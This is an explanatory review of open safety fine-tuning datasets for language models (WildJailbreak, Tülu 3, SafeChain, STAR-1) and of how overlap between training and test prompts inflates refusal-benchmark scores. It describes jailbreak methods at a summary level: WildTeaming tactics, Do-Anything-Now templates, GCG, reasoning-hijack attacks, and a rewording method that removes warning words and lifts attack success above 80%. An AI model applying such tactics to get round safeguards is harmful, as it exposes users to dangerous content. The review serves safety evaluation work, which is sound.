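Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built WildJailbreak with a method they call WildTeaming. They started from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public logs of chatbot conversations in which some users had tried to jailbreak the chatbot without being asked to. The researchers read about 200 of these users' prompts and identified 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to search nearly 17,000 prompts for the same tactics and for new ones. Grouping tactics with similar definitions left about 5,700, such as disguising a harmful request as humour.

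GPT-4 also wrote direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories, along with harmless requests that resemble them. Language models then rewrote both kinds as jailbreaks, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each harmful request. Two filters removed rewritten harmful requests that had drifted off topic or become low-risk. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals to the harmful prompts and helpful replies to the harmless ones.

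| Type of prompt | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | None |
| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | None |
| Jailbreak, harmful | 82,728 | About 2,000 |
| Jailbreak style, harmless | 78,706 | 250 |

Jiang and colleagues describe WildJailbreak's test set as "held-out in-domain", which makes it an in-distribution test. Later researchers also used WildJailbreak prompts in other datasets, including SafeChain, which is for reasoning models.

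Ai2 made WildGuardMix mainly to train the WildGuard classifier. It combines synthetic requests and jailbreaks with real conversations and prompts written by annotators. Its test set, WildGuardTest, has 1,725 items, of which 55% are direct requests and 45% are jailbreaks.

### Early results with WildJailbreak

Jiang and colleagues first experimented with Llama 2 7B, which is now several generations old. They fine-tuned one model on about 300,000 general examples, after removing those that contained refusals, and a second on the same data plus 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, split equally among the four types. For a third model, they replaced the WildJailbreak examples with existing public safety data: Anthropic's data, a dataset from the BeaverTails group and the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks shared online.

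The table gives the ASR for the first three tests and the share of prompts the model did not refuse for the other two.

| Test | General data only | With older safety data | With WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak test, harmful prompts | 71.0% | 67.7% | 1.7% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | 59.1% | 66.0% | 3.1% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 66.0% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| JailbreakTrigger | 40.0% | 36.5% | 13.2% |
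| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 20.5% | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Training on WildJailbreak lowered the model's failure rate on every test, so the model learned to handle more than the prompts produced by one process. But the rate fell most on WildJailbreak's own test, by 98%, compared with 95% on HarmBench, 79% on Do-Anything-Now, 67% on JailbreakTrigger and 34% on XSTest.

The older safety data had a much narrower effect. ASR fell by 39 points on Do-Anything-Now, whose jailbreaks were in the training data, but rose by 7 points on HarmBench. Testing only on Do-Anything-Now would have made the older data look effective. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it did badly elsewhere because many of its preferred answers were better than the alternative but not necessarily good. Chehbouni and colleagues found the same problem in Anthropic's data.

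Training on only direct or only jailbreak-style prompts also gave uneven results, with each model doing well when the form of the request was familiar. The model trained on direct prompts had an ASR of 1.9% on HarmBench but 57.5% on the WildJailbreak test. The model trained on jailbreak-style prompts had ASRs of 20.8% and 2.5%, respectively.

The in-distribution test revealed excessive refusals that XSTest mostly missed. A model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts refused 10.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, close to the 8.8% refused by the model trained on all four types. On WildJailbreak's harmless test prompts, the first model refused 54.4% and the second 1.6%. The first model had learned to refuse prompts that looked like jailbreaks, even harmless ones, and XSTest didn't detect this because it contains only direct requests.

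### What Tülu 3 trained on and how Ai2 tested it

Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which had no fine-tuning, and trained them in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on 939,344 prompts with example answers.
2. Preference training on pairs of answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems.

The first stage included 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Together they made up about 12% of the prompts. When the researchers left them out, the 8B model's average safety score after the first stage was 74.7 instead of 93.1, while most of its other skills stayed about the same. However, the tests in this average differ widely in how they are related to the training prompts.

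| Safety test | Prompts | Link to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak test | 2,210 | Test part of WildJailbreak |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | Test part of WildGuardMix |
| XSTest | 450 | Its categories inspired WildJailbreak's direct harmless prompts |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | Many of its jailbreaks also appear in the chat logs behind WildJailbreak |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Some of its text also appeared in WildGuardMix and WildChat |
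| HarmBench | About 320 | Some of its text also appeared in WildJailbreak |

The Do-Anything-Now test puts HarmBench behaviours into jailbreak templates, so those two tests are not independent of each other either. WildGuard, which was trained on data from WildGuardMix, judged the answers in all six tests. That link probably matters less, because WildGuard only has to recognise whether an answer is a refusal.

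### How the researchers removed test prompts

Lambert and colleagues searched the training prompts for 8-grams, runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), that also occur in a test prompt. They counted a token in a test prompt as matched if it belonged to a shared 8-gram. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if a single training prompt matched more than 50% of its tokens, and a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in any test. They dropped a contaminated dataset entirely if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts.

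Suppose the training data contain the hotel request from earlier, "Explain how to sneak a cat into a hotel that bans pets", and each word counts as one token. The near-duplicate test prompt "Please explain how to sneak a cat into a hotel which bans pets" has 13 words, nine of which belong to shared 8-grams. That is 69%, so the check catches it. If the test prompt instead only replaces "cat" with "kitten", the longest shared run is six words, so none of its words count as matches and both prompts stay in their datasets.

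Every 8-gram in a 12-word sentence includes the middle four words, so changing any one of those four prevents a match. A request of fewer than eight words can never match. Direct harmful requests are often short, so they are easy to miss.

With long jailbreaks the check errs in the other direction. Suppose two prompts use the same 188-word template around different 12-word requests. They share about 94% of their text, so they match even if the requests have nothing in common. This probably explains much of the pattern in the overlaps that Lambert and colleagues found before cleaning:

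| Training dataset | Test | Share of test prompts that overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7% |
| WildGuardMix | JailbreakTrigger | 19.0% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | JailbreakTrigger | 9.0% |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | 8.2% |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 6.3% |

The researchers removed 5.4% of the WildChat subset, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak. They left out all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which overlapped with 90.3% of the Do-Anything-Now test.

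Their list includes every overlap above 5%, and neither Ai2 dataset is listed as overlapping with its own test set. The check looks for copied text, not a shared source, so by this measure WildJailbreak overlapped less with its own test set than with HarmBench, which a different team wrote.

Embeddings can in principle catch rewordings. Lambert and colleagues tried them, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt that was only similar in kind. The request about the cat and the one about the hotel bathrobe might well score as close matches, although they concern different acts. Reading the closest matches would settle such cases, but is impractical for hundreds of thousands of training prompts.

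Giving up on embeddings was reasonable if the goal was to remove copies, but it left the developers with no measure of general similarity, which matters most for a refusal test. They could not have removed all the similar prompts anyway, because those prompts were the safety training data.

### The scores against Llama 3.1 Instruct

Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models use the same base models as Tülu 3, so differences between the two families come from the later training. Higher scores in the table are better. On XSTest and the WildJailbreak test, models also earn credit for answering harmless prompts.

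| Test | Llama 8B | Tülu 8B, first stage | Tülu 8B, final | Llama 70B | Tülu 70B, first stage | Tülu 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak test | 65.6 | 86.7 | 78.8 | 59.2 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 81.3 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 90.4 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 95.3 | 86.7 |
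| Do-Anything-Now | 45.0 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 67.7 |
| Average | 75.2 | 93.1 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 94.4 | 88.3 |

The final 8B model beat Llama on all six tests. Its largest lead was 17 points on Do-Anything-Now, which is not an Ai2 test. Its lead averaged 12.8 points on the two Ai2 tests and 9.1 on the other four, so familiarity with the Ai2 prompts can explain only a small part of it.

At 70B the gap was much wider. The final model gained an average of 22.3 points on the two Ai2 tests and 6.5 on the others. It gained 27 points on the WildJailbreak test but lost 12 on Do-Anything-Now. That loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points for 300 independent prompts. The true standard error is somewhat larger because the prompts share templates.

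Tülu fell behind Llama on Do-Anything-Now at the larger size because Llama's score improved more. Llama rose from 45.0 to 80.0 between the two sizes, while Tülu rose only from 62.0 to 67.7. Meta did not publish its fine-tuning data, so nobody outside the company can check whether Llama had trained on similar jailbreaks.

HarmBench provides the best evidence that Tülu's safety training carried over to other people's prompts. Llama 70B failed to refuse 19.4% of the HarmBench prompts and Tülu 70B only 2.2%, a reduction of 89%. The reduction was only slightly larger on WildGuardTest, at 94%, even though its prompts came from the same source as half of the main safety data. The shared source seems to have made little difference for direct requests.

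About 20 of Tülu's 38 additional refusals on HarmBench at 8B were for requests for copyrighted text. Tülu refused all of these requests, while Llama refused 75%. Both models refused 97.6% of requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, so Tülu's HarmBench lead is not evidence of better protection against the most dangerous requests.

Including the Ai2 tests in the average can change which model looks safest. Tülu 3 70B averaged 88.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 87.0. Without the WildJailbreak test and WildGuardTest, which came from Tülu's training sources, Tülu would have averaged 86.2 and Qwen 90.8. This doesn't prove that Qwen was safer, because its training data are undisclosed and the remaining tests have their own flaws.

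Ai2 later applied the same approach to the 405B version of Llama 3.1. The final model averaged 86.7 on the six tests, compared with 86.8 for Meta's own version.

### Why scores fell after the first stage

Both smaller models were better at refusing after the first training stage than at the end. The 8B model's average fell from 93.1 to 85.5 and the 70B model's from 94.4 to 88.3, mostly during preference training. A likely cause is that GPT-4o rated the answers used in that stage for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not separately for harmlessness.

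Some of the decline was a tradeoff for less over-refusal, since XSTest scores rose slightly at both sizes. But the losses were very uneven: scores fell by 26 points on Do-Anything-Now at both sizes and by about 9 or 10 on JailbreakTrigger, but by less than one on WildGuardTest. On the WildJailbreak test, they fell by 8 points at 8B and 2 at 70B.

The models may have kept their resistance to the kinds of jailbreak they had trained on most and lost resistance to other kinds. The comparison is imperfect because the WildJailbreak test includes harmless prompts, on which a less cautious model does better. Even so, a developer who followed only the two Ai2 tests would have noticed little of the decline at 70B.

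The final models still refused nearly all direct requests. Tülu 3 70B scored 97.8 on HarmBench, but 67.7 when the same benchmark's behaviours were placed inside Do-Anything-Now templates. The templates must account for nearly all of that 30-point gap.

### The missing unseen test

Ai2 divided its evaluations into a development suite, which guided decisions during training, and an unseen suite, which the team did not look at until the models were finished. The unseen suite covers knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction-following, but Lambert and colleagues state that it has no safety test. The team therefore had all six safety tests available while choosing the training data, and some of its choices may have suited those tests in particular.

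The Tülu 3 instruction-following results show how much an unseen test can reveal. The development test, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys 25 types of constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The team generated about 30,000 training prompts covering the same 25 types. They then wrote the unseen test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 different constraints.

In one experiment, Lambert and colleagues left out these prompts, along with maths and coding prompts generated in a similar way. The 8B model's IFEval score after the first stage fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but its IFEval-OOD score hardly changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. The extra data had taught the model to follow the constraints in IFEval, the development test, with no measurable benefit on the new constraints in IFEval-OOD. The researchers acknowledge that they had overfitted to IFEval.

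Without a matching pair of safety tests, nobody can tell how much of Tülu's safety score has the same explanation. The HarmBench results suggest the problem is much milder for direct requests. The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks, because Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger use fixed, public attacks and the developers could see the scores throughout.

### Ranking training examples with test prompts

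Ai2 adapted the Tülu 3 data for its OLMo 2 models, and researchers still use both the data and the safety tests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used them to study which training examples affect refusal. They relied on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example had slightly more weight in training:

influence of example z = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

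Here f measures how probable a set of target refusals is under the model, and L(z) is the training loss on example z. The gradients ∇f and ∇L(z) give the directions in which small changes to the model would raise each quantity fastest. H describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data, which determines how far the model would move if the example's weight changed. A positive result means giving the example more weight should make the target refusals more likely.

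Luo and colleagues calculated f using 300 harmful prompts, 100 each from HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuard's data. They ranked 64,000 training examples by influence, replaced the answers in the top 1,600 with refusals, and retrained OLMo 2 7B. For comparison, they did the same with 1,600 random examples. They then tested the models on benchmarks that included the same three sources.

The paper describes the 300 prompts as held out and says the researchers checked them against the training data. For a separate experiment on unanswerable questions, it says that the prompts used for ranking do not appear in the evaluation, but it does not say this about the safety prompts.

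For HarmBench, some overlap with the scored test is likely. Its validation set has only 80 text behaviours, so a sample of 100 must include at least 20 test behaviours, unless the researchers also drew on other material, such as HarmBench's adversarial-training set. They do not seem to have removed 100 prompts before scoring, because the published scores fit a full test of 320 prompts. For example, 83.8% corresponds to 268 out of 320, but no whole number out of 220 gives that percentage.

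The model did not train on these prompts, so any effect would be indirect. If the ranking favoured examples useful for particular test prompts, the top-ranked examples should outperform random ones most on the three benchmarks that supplied prompts.

| Test | Supplied prompts for the ranking | No rewriting | Top-ranked examples rewritten | Random examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Yes | 84.1% | 85.9% | 84.4% |
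| WildJailbreak, harmful | Yes | 79.2% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| WildGuardTest | Yes | 93.7% | 95.2% | 91.7% |
| JailbreakTrigger | No | 76.3% | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| Do-Anything-Now | Only through HarmBench behaviours | 69.3% | 75.0% | 67.3% |

The average advantage over random examples was 4.5 points on the first three tests and 6.1 on the other two. On HarmBench it was only 1.5 points, or about five prompts. Overlap therefore probably did not produce the main result. A published list of the 300 prompts would show whether it did.

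The improvement also came with much more over-refusal. The XSTest score fell from 51.6% to 25.2% when Luo and colleagues rewrote the top-ranked examples. They attribute the drop to the broad mix of prompts used for the ranking.

### An outside test of the Tülu 3 data

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the full Tülu 3 data. The GCG attack then succeeded on 48% of JailbreakBench requests for Qwen, 38% for Llama and 48% for Olmo. Training on more than 100,000 safety prompts had not made these models robust to an attack tailored to them, though small models may be easier to attack than the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu.

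The researchers next removed the 20% of training examples whose effect on a model most resembled that of unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on the rest, which they call SafeTulu, lowered the success rates to 37%, 30% and 41%. When a language model instead read the examples and chose which 20% to remove, the rates were 47%, 39% and 46%, almost the same as with all the data.

Many of the examples Reddy and colleagues removed looked harmless, such as simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. They do not claim that these features cause unsafe behaviour, but their result means that a model's refusals depend on its ordinary training data as well as its safety data. Comparing safety prompts with test prompts would not detect the influence of the ordinary data.

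## Reasoning models trained on pooled public prompts

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. From early 2025, academic teams gave open reasoning models separate safety training, using harmful requests from public datasets such as WildJailbreak. Reusing prompts takes little effort, but pooling more datasets makes it more likely that the training data includes the sources of the standard tests.

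### Why reasoning models needed separate safety training

The open reasoning models of early 2025 often complied with harmful requests. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on StrongREJECT and on 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and none did well on both. Several were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its large R1 model. The 7B model in this group gave safe answers to only 36.4% of StrongREJECT prompts.

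This is partly because DeepSeek made most of the small versions from base models, which had little or no training to refuse. The 70B version started from a Llama model that did have safety training, but when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it rated the 70B version's less safe more often than the original Llama's.

The reasoning also contributed to unsafe answers. When Jiang and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, which forced the 7B model to answer immediately, its share of safe answers rose to 99.7% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak. The model could evidently refuse without further training, so safety training may mostly bring out an ability that these models already have. That would help explain why small datasets can be enough.

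Skipping the reasoning defeats the purpose of a reasoning model, so developers wanted training examples that combined reasoning with a safe answer. OpenAI had described a method for training models to reason about written safety policies, but the method relied on private data.

### SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 12,500 each of direct harmful, direct harmless, jailbreak-style harmful and jailbreak-style harmless prompts. DeepSeek's 70B model generated five answers to each prompt, with reasoning. The researchers kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rated all five answers safe, and then chose one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples.

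The filter removed about 31% of the direct harmful requests and 26% of the harmful jailbreaks. These were presumably the prompts the 70B model was most likely to fail on, so the requests left in SafeChain are easier on average.

The researchers fine-tuned the 7B and 8B models on SafeChain, whose prompts come from the same source as the WildJailbreak test. The share of safe answers rose by an average of 16 points on StrongREJECT, which has no known source in common with WildJailbreak, and by 13 points on WildJailbreak. The models therefore showed no visible advantage on the test that shared a source with their training prompts.

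For comparison, they trained the same models on the same 40,000 prompts with short GPT-3.5 answers instead of reasoning. The 7B model then gave safe answers to 96.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 61.2% after SafeChain training. Both training sets had the same overlap with the test, so the 36-point difference must come from the answers. However, the short answers also cut the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%, while SafeChain left it at 39.6%.

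Llama Guard also judged the final tests, so the training answers had already passed the same check used in testing. Its labels matched human labels on 88.2% of the 272 answers the researchers checked.

### STAR-1

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, started with 529,816 prompts from 18 public datasets and reduced them to 1,000 examples:

1. They removed duplicates and prompts that resembled their test prompts, leaving 40,961.
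2. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, each with a written safety policy.
3. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored each example for safety, use of the right policy rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 scored 10 out of 10 on all three.
5. A program repeatedly removed examples from over-represented datasets and categories until 1,000 remained.

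In the last step, the program scored each example by multiplying its dataset's share of all examples by its category's share. If a dataset supplied 20% of the examples and a category contained 30%, an example in both would score 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The program removed the example with the highest score, but kept any whose dataset or category had a below-average share.

The original pool was less varied than its size suggests. About 261,000 entries came from WildJailbreak, roughly half of them harmless prompts. Another 185,100 came from BeaverTails, which has fewer than 17,000 different prompts. Half of the 18 datasets drew at least partly on Anthropic's transcripts or preference data. The 18 included HarmBench and the TDC set but not AdvBench, though some AdvBench prompts entered through HEx-PHI, UltraSafety and SALAD-Bench.

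Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five DeepSeek models, from 1.5B to 32B, on the 1,000 examples. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. Averaged over four safety tests, the share of safe answers rose from 54% to 94%, while reasoning scores fell by about 1 point. The models also refused too many safe XSTest prompts. Adding 915 harmless rewrites of the training requests reduced these refusals in two of the models, but lowered their safety scores by about 4 points.

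When the researchers removed the reasoning from the same 1,000 examples, the average for the three smallest models fell from 92.7% to 74.3%. Reasoning therefore helped here, whereas in the SafeChain experiment the models trained on short answers were safer. The results may differ because 40,000 short answers teach a model to skip its reasoning, and skipping it is enough to make these models refuse, while 1,000 are too few to teach this.

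### How the gains compare across tests

Wang and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on SafeChain. The table gives the average share of safe answers for those two models.

| Test | Link to SafeChain | Link to STAR-1 | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Same source | Same source | 51.6% | 70.6% | 86.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Independent | Shared upstream source | 27.2% | 64.9% | 96.2% |
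| JailbreakBench | Independent | Shared upstream sources | 28.0% | 63.5% | 97.0% |
| WildChat | Nearly independent | Nearly independent | 55.6% | 84.9% | 87.7% |

The WildChat test consists of 370 real user prompts that a moderation tool scored as highly harmful. Its only known link to either dataset is that some of WildJailbreak's jailbreak tactics came from the same chat logs.

Training on SafeChain raised scores least, by 19 points, on WildJailbreak, which is also the source of its training prompts. Scores rose 29 points on WildChat and 36 to 38 on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which are independent of SafeChain. Training on STAR-1 raised scores by 35 points on WildJailbreak, 32 on WildChat, and 69 on both StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which share upstream sources with STAR-1. These differences partly reflect the kind of prompt, because WildJailbreak tests jailbreaks while StrongREJECT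 and JailbreakBench use direct requests.

Comparing the two datasets on the same test removes that problem. STAR-1 led SafeChain by 31 to 34 points on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which share sources with STAR-1 but not with SafeChain. Its lead was 16 points on WildJailbreak and only 3 on WildChat. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of STAR-1 made from lower-scoring examples. It scored higher than SafeChain on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench but 6 and 8 points lower on WildChat.

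You would expect this pattern if some of STAR-1's advantage came from blunt requests like those in AdvBench and HarmBench. It could also arise if WildChat scores are close to a ceiling, since even the 32B model reached only 91.6%.

Comparing the STAR-1 models with the ordinary chat versions of the five models also gives some evidence of a same-source advantage. The STAR-1 models gave 72% fewer unsafe answers than the chat versions on WildJailbreak, and 47% to 53% fewer on the other three tests. But WildJailbreak was also the only jailbreak test, so the shared source may not explain the larger difference.

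### Training on direct requests only

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained DeepSeek's 7B, 8B and 14B models on both SafeChain and STAR-1. To keep jailbreaks out-of-distribution, they used only SafeChain's roughly 20,000 direct prompts. They used all of STAR-1, including the 915 harmless rewrites.

The training and test prompts were not fully separated. WildJailbreak's jailbreaks are rewritten versions of direct requests like those that remained in SafeChain, so only the jailbreak wording was new. STAR-1 was selected from a pool that included WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, and some may remain in the final dataset.

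The study also introduced SInternal, a method that trains a model to judge whether its own answers are safe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the example judgments for prompts from WildJailbreak and STAR-1. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for the three models.

| Test | Link to the STAR-1 training requests | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
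| StrongREJECT | Shared upstream source | 45.4% | 34.2% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | StrongREJECT requests, disguised by an attacking model | 48.3% | 39.5% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| WildJailbreak | Same source | 49.6% | 44.0% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Fortress | Independent | 47.6% | 47.1% | 29.2% | 20.1% |
| Trotter | Attack on multi-step reasoning | 38.5% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| HCoT | Attack that hijacks the model's reasoning | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 92.0% |

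Jailbreak-R1, WildJailbreak and Fortress (a set of requests about national security and public safety) are easier to compare than the tests in the STAR-1 paper, because all three are jailbreak tests and the untrained models' ASRs on them were within 2 points of one another. STAR-1 training cut ASR by 80% on Jailbreak-R1, 55% on WildJailbreak and 39% on Fortress. The models were therefore better protected against requests related to the training data, although differences between the attacks could explain some of the gap. STAR-1 training made almost no difference on the two attacks aimed at reasoning.

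SafeChain barely changed the average on Fortress, but its Fortress and Trotter figures are the same for the 7B and 8B models, which may be a copying error.

SInternal used many of the same prompts as STAR-1 but protected the models better on every test except StrongREJECT. Its advantage on Fortress means that how a team uses the prompts affects how well the training carries over to new ones. But SInternal still reduced ASR more on WildJailbreak (72%) than on Fortress (58%), so the gap between related and independent requests remained.

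Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, using safety prompts from WildJailbreak and STAR-1. The average ASR on StrongREJECT was at most 1.1%, whether they started from the untrained models, SafeChain, STAR-1 or SInternal. On Fortress it ranged from 6.3% for SInternal to 16.1% for the untrained models. A developer who tested only on StrongREJECT would have missed nearly all of this difference.

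They also asked the models to judge whether answers were safe. After STAR-1 training, the models refused more harmful requests but became worse at recognising harmful answers. Their F1 score, which combines how many unsafe answers a model finds with how often its warnings are right, fell by 12 to 17 points. This is consistent with refusals that depend on surface features, but judging an answer is a different task from refusing a request.

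*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from partly the same team, also used SafeChain and STAR-1 as baselines. Averaged over two of the same models and Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 reduced unsafe answers by 55% on WildJailbreak and 44% on Fortress, close to the other study's figures. On HarmBench, it reduced them by 92%.

HarmBench is a poor test of models trained on STAR-1 because it was one of the dataset's sources. The STAR-1 pool contained 300 HarmBench prompts, but HarmBench's official validation set has only 100 behaviours. If the pool used the official lists, at least 200 of the prompts must have come from the test set. It is unclear how many of these test-set prompts were among the final 1,000 training examples.

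Training on SafeChain also made one model, Qwen3-8B, less safe. Its share of safe answers to StrongREJECT prompts fell from 95.2% to 84.6%. DeepSeek's 70B model, which generated SafeChain's answers, gave safe answers to only 55.3% of the same prompts, and learning to imitate its reasoning may have weakened Qwen's existing safety training.

### Training on the prompts a model gets wrong

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) studies a dataset chosen to be difficult for the model being trained. The models were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are chat models without long reasoning, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models.

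The models answered 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 64 times each. Three judges labelled the answers by majority vote. The researchers kept the prompts that sometimes but not always produced a harmful answer, about 2,400 for each model. They fine-tuned each model on the hardest half of its prompts, paired with its own safe answers. In a mixed version, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

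| Test | Link to training | 8B: before / hard / mixed | 3B: before / hard / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak evaluation part | Same source | 11.5% / 2.1% / 5.1% | 20.1% / 1.1% / 3.4% |
| WildGuardMix jailbreaks | Same institute, some shared text | 3.2% / 0.3% / 2.9% | 6.5% / 0.0% / 1.8% |
| ClearHarm | Independent | 1.1% / 0.1% / 0.1% | 8.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |

These attack success rates (ASR) fell proportionally at least as much on ClearHarm, a separate set of plainly harmful requests, as on WildJailbreak. The 8B model had little room to improve on ClearHarm, but a control experiment strengthens the result. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts alone, in the same number as in the mixed version, raised ASR on ClearHarm to 8.1% for the 8B model and 16.6% for the 3B model, increases that the hard prompts more than offset.

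The models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. After training on hard prompts alone, the 8B model refused 83.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts, up from 22.4%, and 32.0% of WildGuardMix's plain harmless prompts, up from 4.5%. Some of the improvement on ClearHarm may therefore come from indiscriminate refusal. In the mixed version, the two rates were 49.0% and 14.3%, and performance on ClearHarm was no worse.

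Familiarity had a small effect on over-refusal. The harmless prompts in the mixed version came from WildJailbreak, and adding them reduced refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts more on WildJailbreak than on WildGuardMix. The difference ranged from 1 to 14 points across four comparisons, which covered both models, each trained on hard or randomly chosen prompts.

### Why a 13-word match is a weak check

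In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to list possible harms and ways to avoid them before answering. They used about 30,000 exchanges from NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the lists of harms. They report an attack success rate of zero on "held-out" StrongREJECT prompts. The upper confidence limit for each run was 3%, which corresponds to roughly 100 prompts.

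A common way to check that test prompts are absent from training data is to search for shared 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive words. The check for Tülu 3 was similar but used 8-grams. The 13-gram search works reasonably well for long documents, but many harmful requests are hardly longer than 13 words. The request about sneaking a cat into a hotel has only 12, so the search would miss even an exact copy.

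A 13-gram check can also miss slightly longer requests when a single word is changed. In a 20-word request, changing any one of words 8 to 13 removes every match, and in any request of up to 25 words, changing one word in the middle is enough. Finding no 13-gram matches therefore rules out little more than exact copies of the longer prompts.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter procedure for STAR-1. They searched for 8-grams shared by training and test prompts, then removed training prompts whose word-based similarity to a test prompt was above 0.6, using a measure that gives more weight to rare words. Finally, they removed training prompts whose sentence embeddings had a similarity above 0.7 to those of a test prompt.

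These filters should have removed most copies and close paraphrases of StrongREJECT prompts. But in the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, STAR-1 training cut ASR by 97% on StrongREJECT and by 80% on disguised versions of the same requests, but by only 39% on Fortress. Even after filtering, StrongREJECT scores poorly predicted Fortress scores.

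## Benchmark requests reworded without their warning words

A model that refuses benchmark requests because it recognises the harm in them should also refuse them when they are reworded. In 2026, Golchin and Wetter tested this by rewriting three public datasets to remove openly negative language. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from about 4% to 88%. The rewriting also moved the requests into fictional settings, so the change in vocabulary is not the only possible explanation for the increase.

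### The rewording experiment

Golchin and Wetter first counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench's standard behaviours. Many were "triggering cues", their term for expressions that openly signal a harmful purpose. Some, like "steal", sound bad in almost any context, while others, like "without getting caught", are made of ordinary words that sound bad only together. The researchers argue that real attackers rarely state their purpose so openly.

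They rewrote a few requests by hand, then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the rest with eight examples to follow. Each rewrite replaced the triggering cues with neutral or descriptive language, and real people, institutions and situations with invented ones, such as those of a game world. The rewrites were meant to keep the harmful purpose and all the relevant details, so that somebody could still apply the answer in real life.

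The ten models ranged from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Dataset | Requests | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, reworded | Lowest and highest model, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, without near-duplicates | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% | 79.7% and 95.7% |
| HarmBench, standard behaviours | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% | 70.5% and 89.0% |
| StrongREJECT, without its AdvBench prompts | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% | 74.0% and 96.5% |

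Every model gave harmful answers much more often when the requests were reworded, and the models' ranking changed. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the original AdvBench requests but answered 81% of the reworded ones. The smallest increase was 44 percentage points, for Grok 4 on HarmBench, where it had already answered 36% of the original requests.

The researchers based their method only on AdvBench and HarmBench, so the StrongREJECT result means that the method also works on requests they had not studied. However, StrongREJECT is closely related to AdvBench.

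Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 revise the failed requests two to four more times, which raised the attack success rate to between 90% and 100%. Those rates apply to an attacker who keeps retrying. The rate after the first rewrite is a fairer comparison with the original dataset, because each request gets only one attempt.

### What changed besides the words

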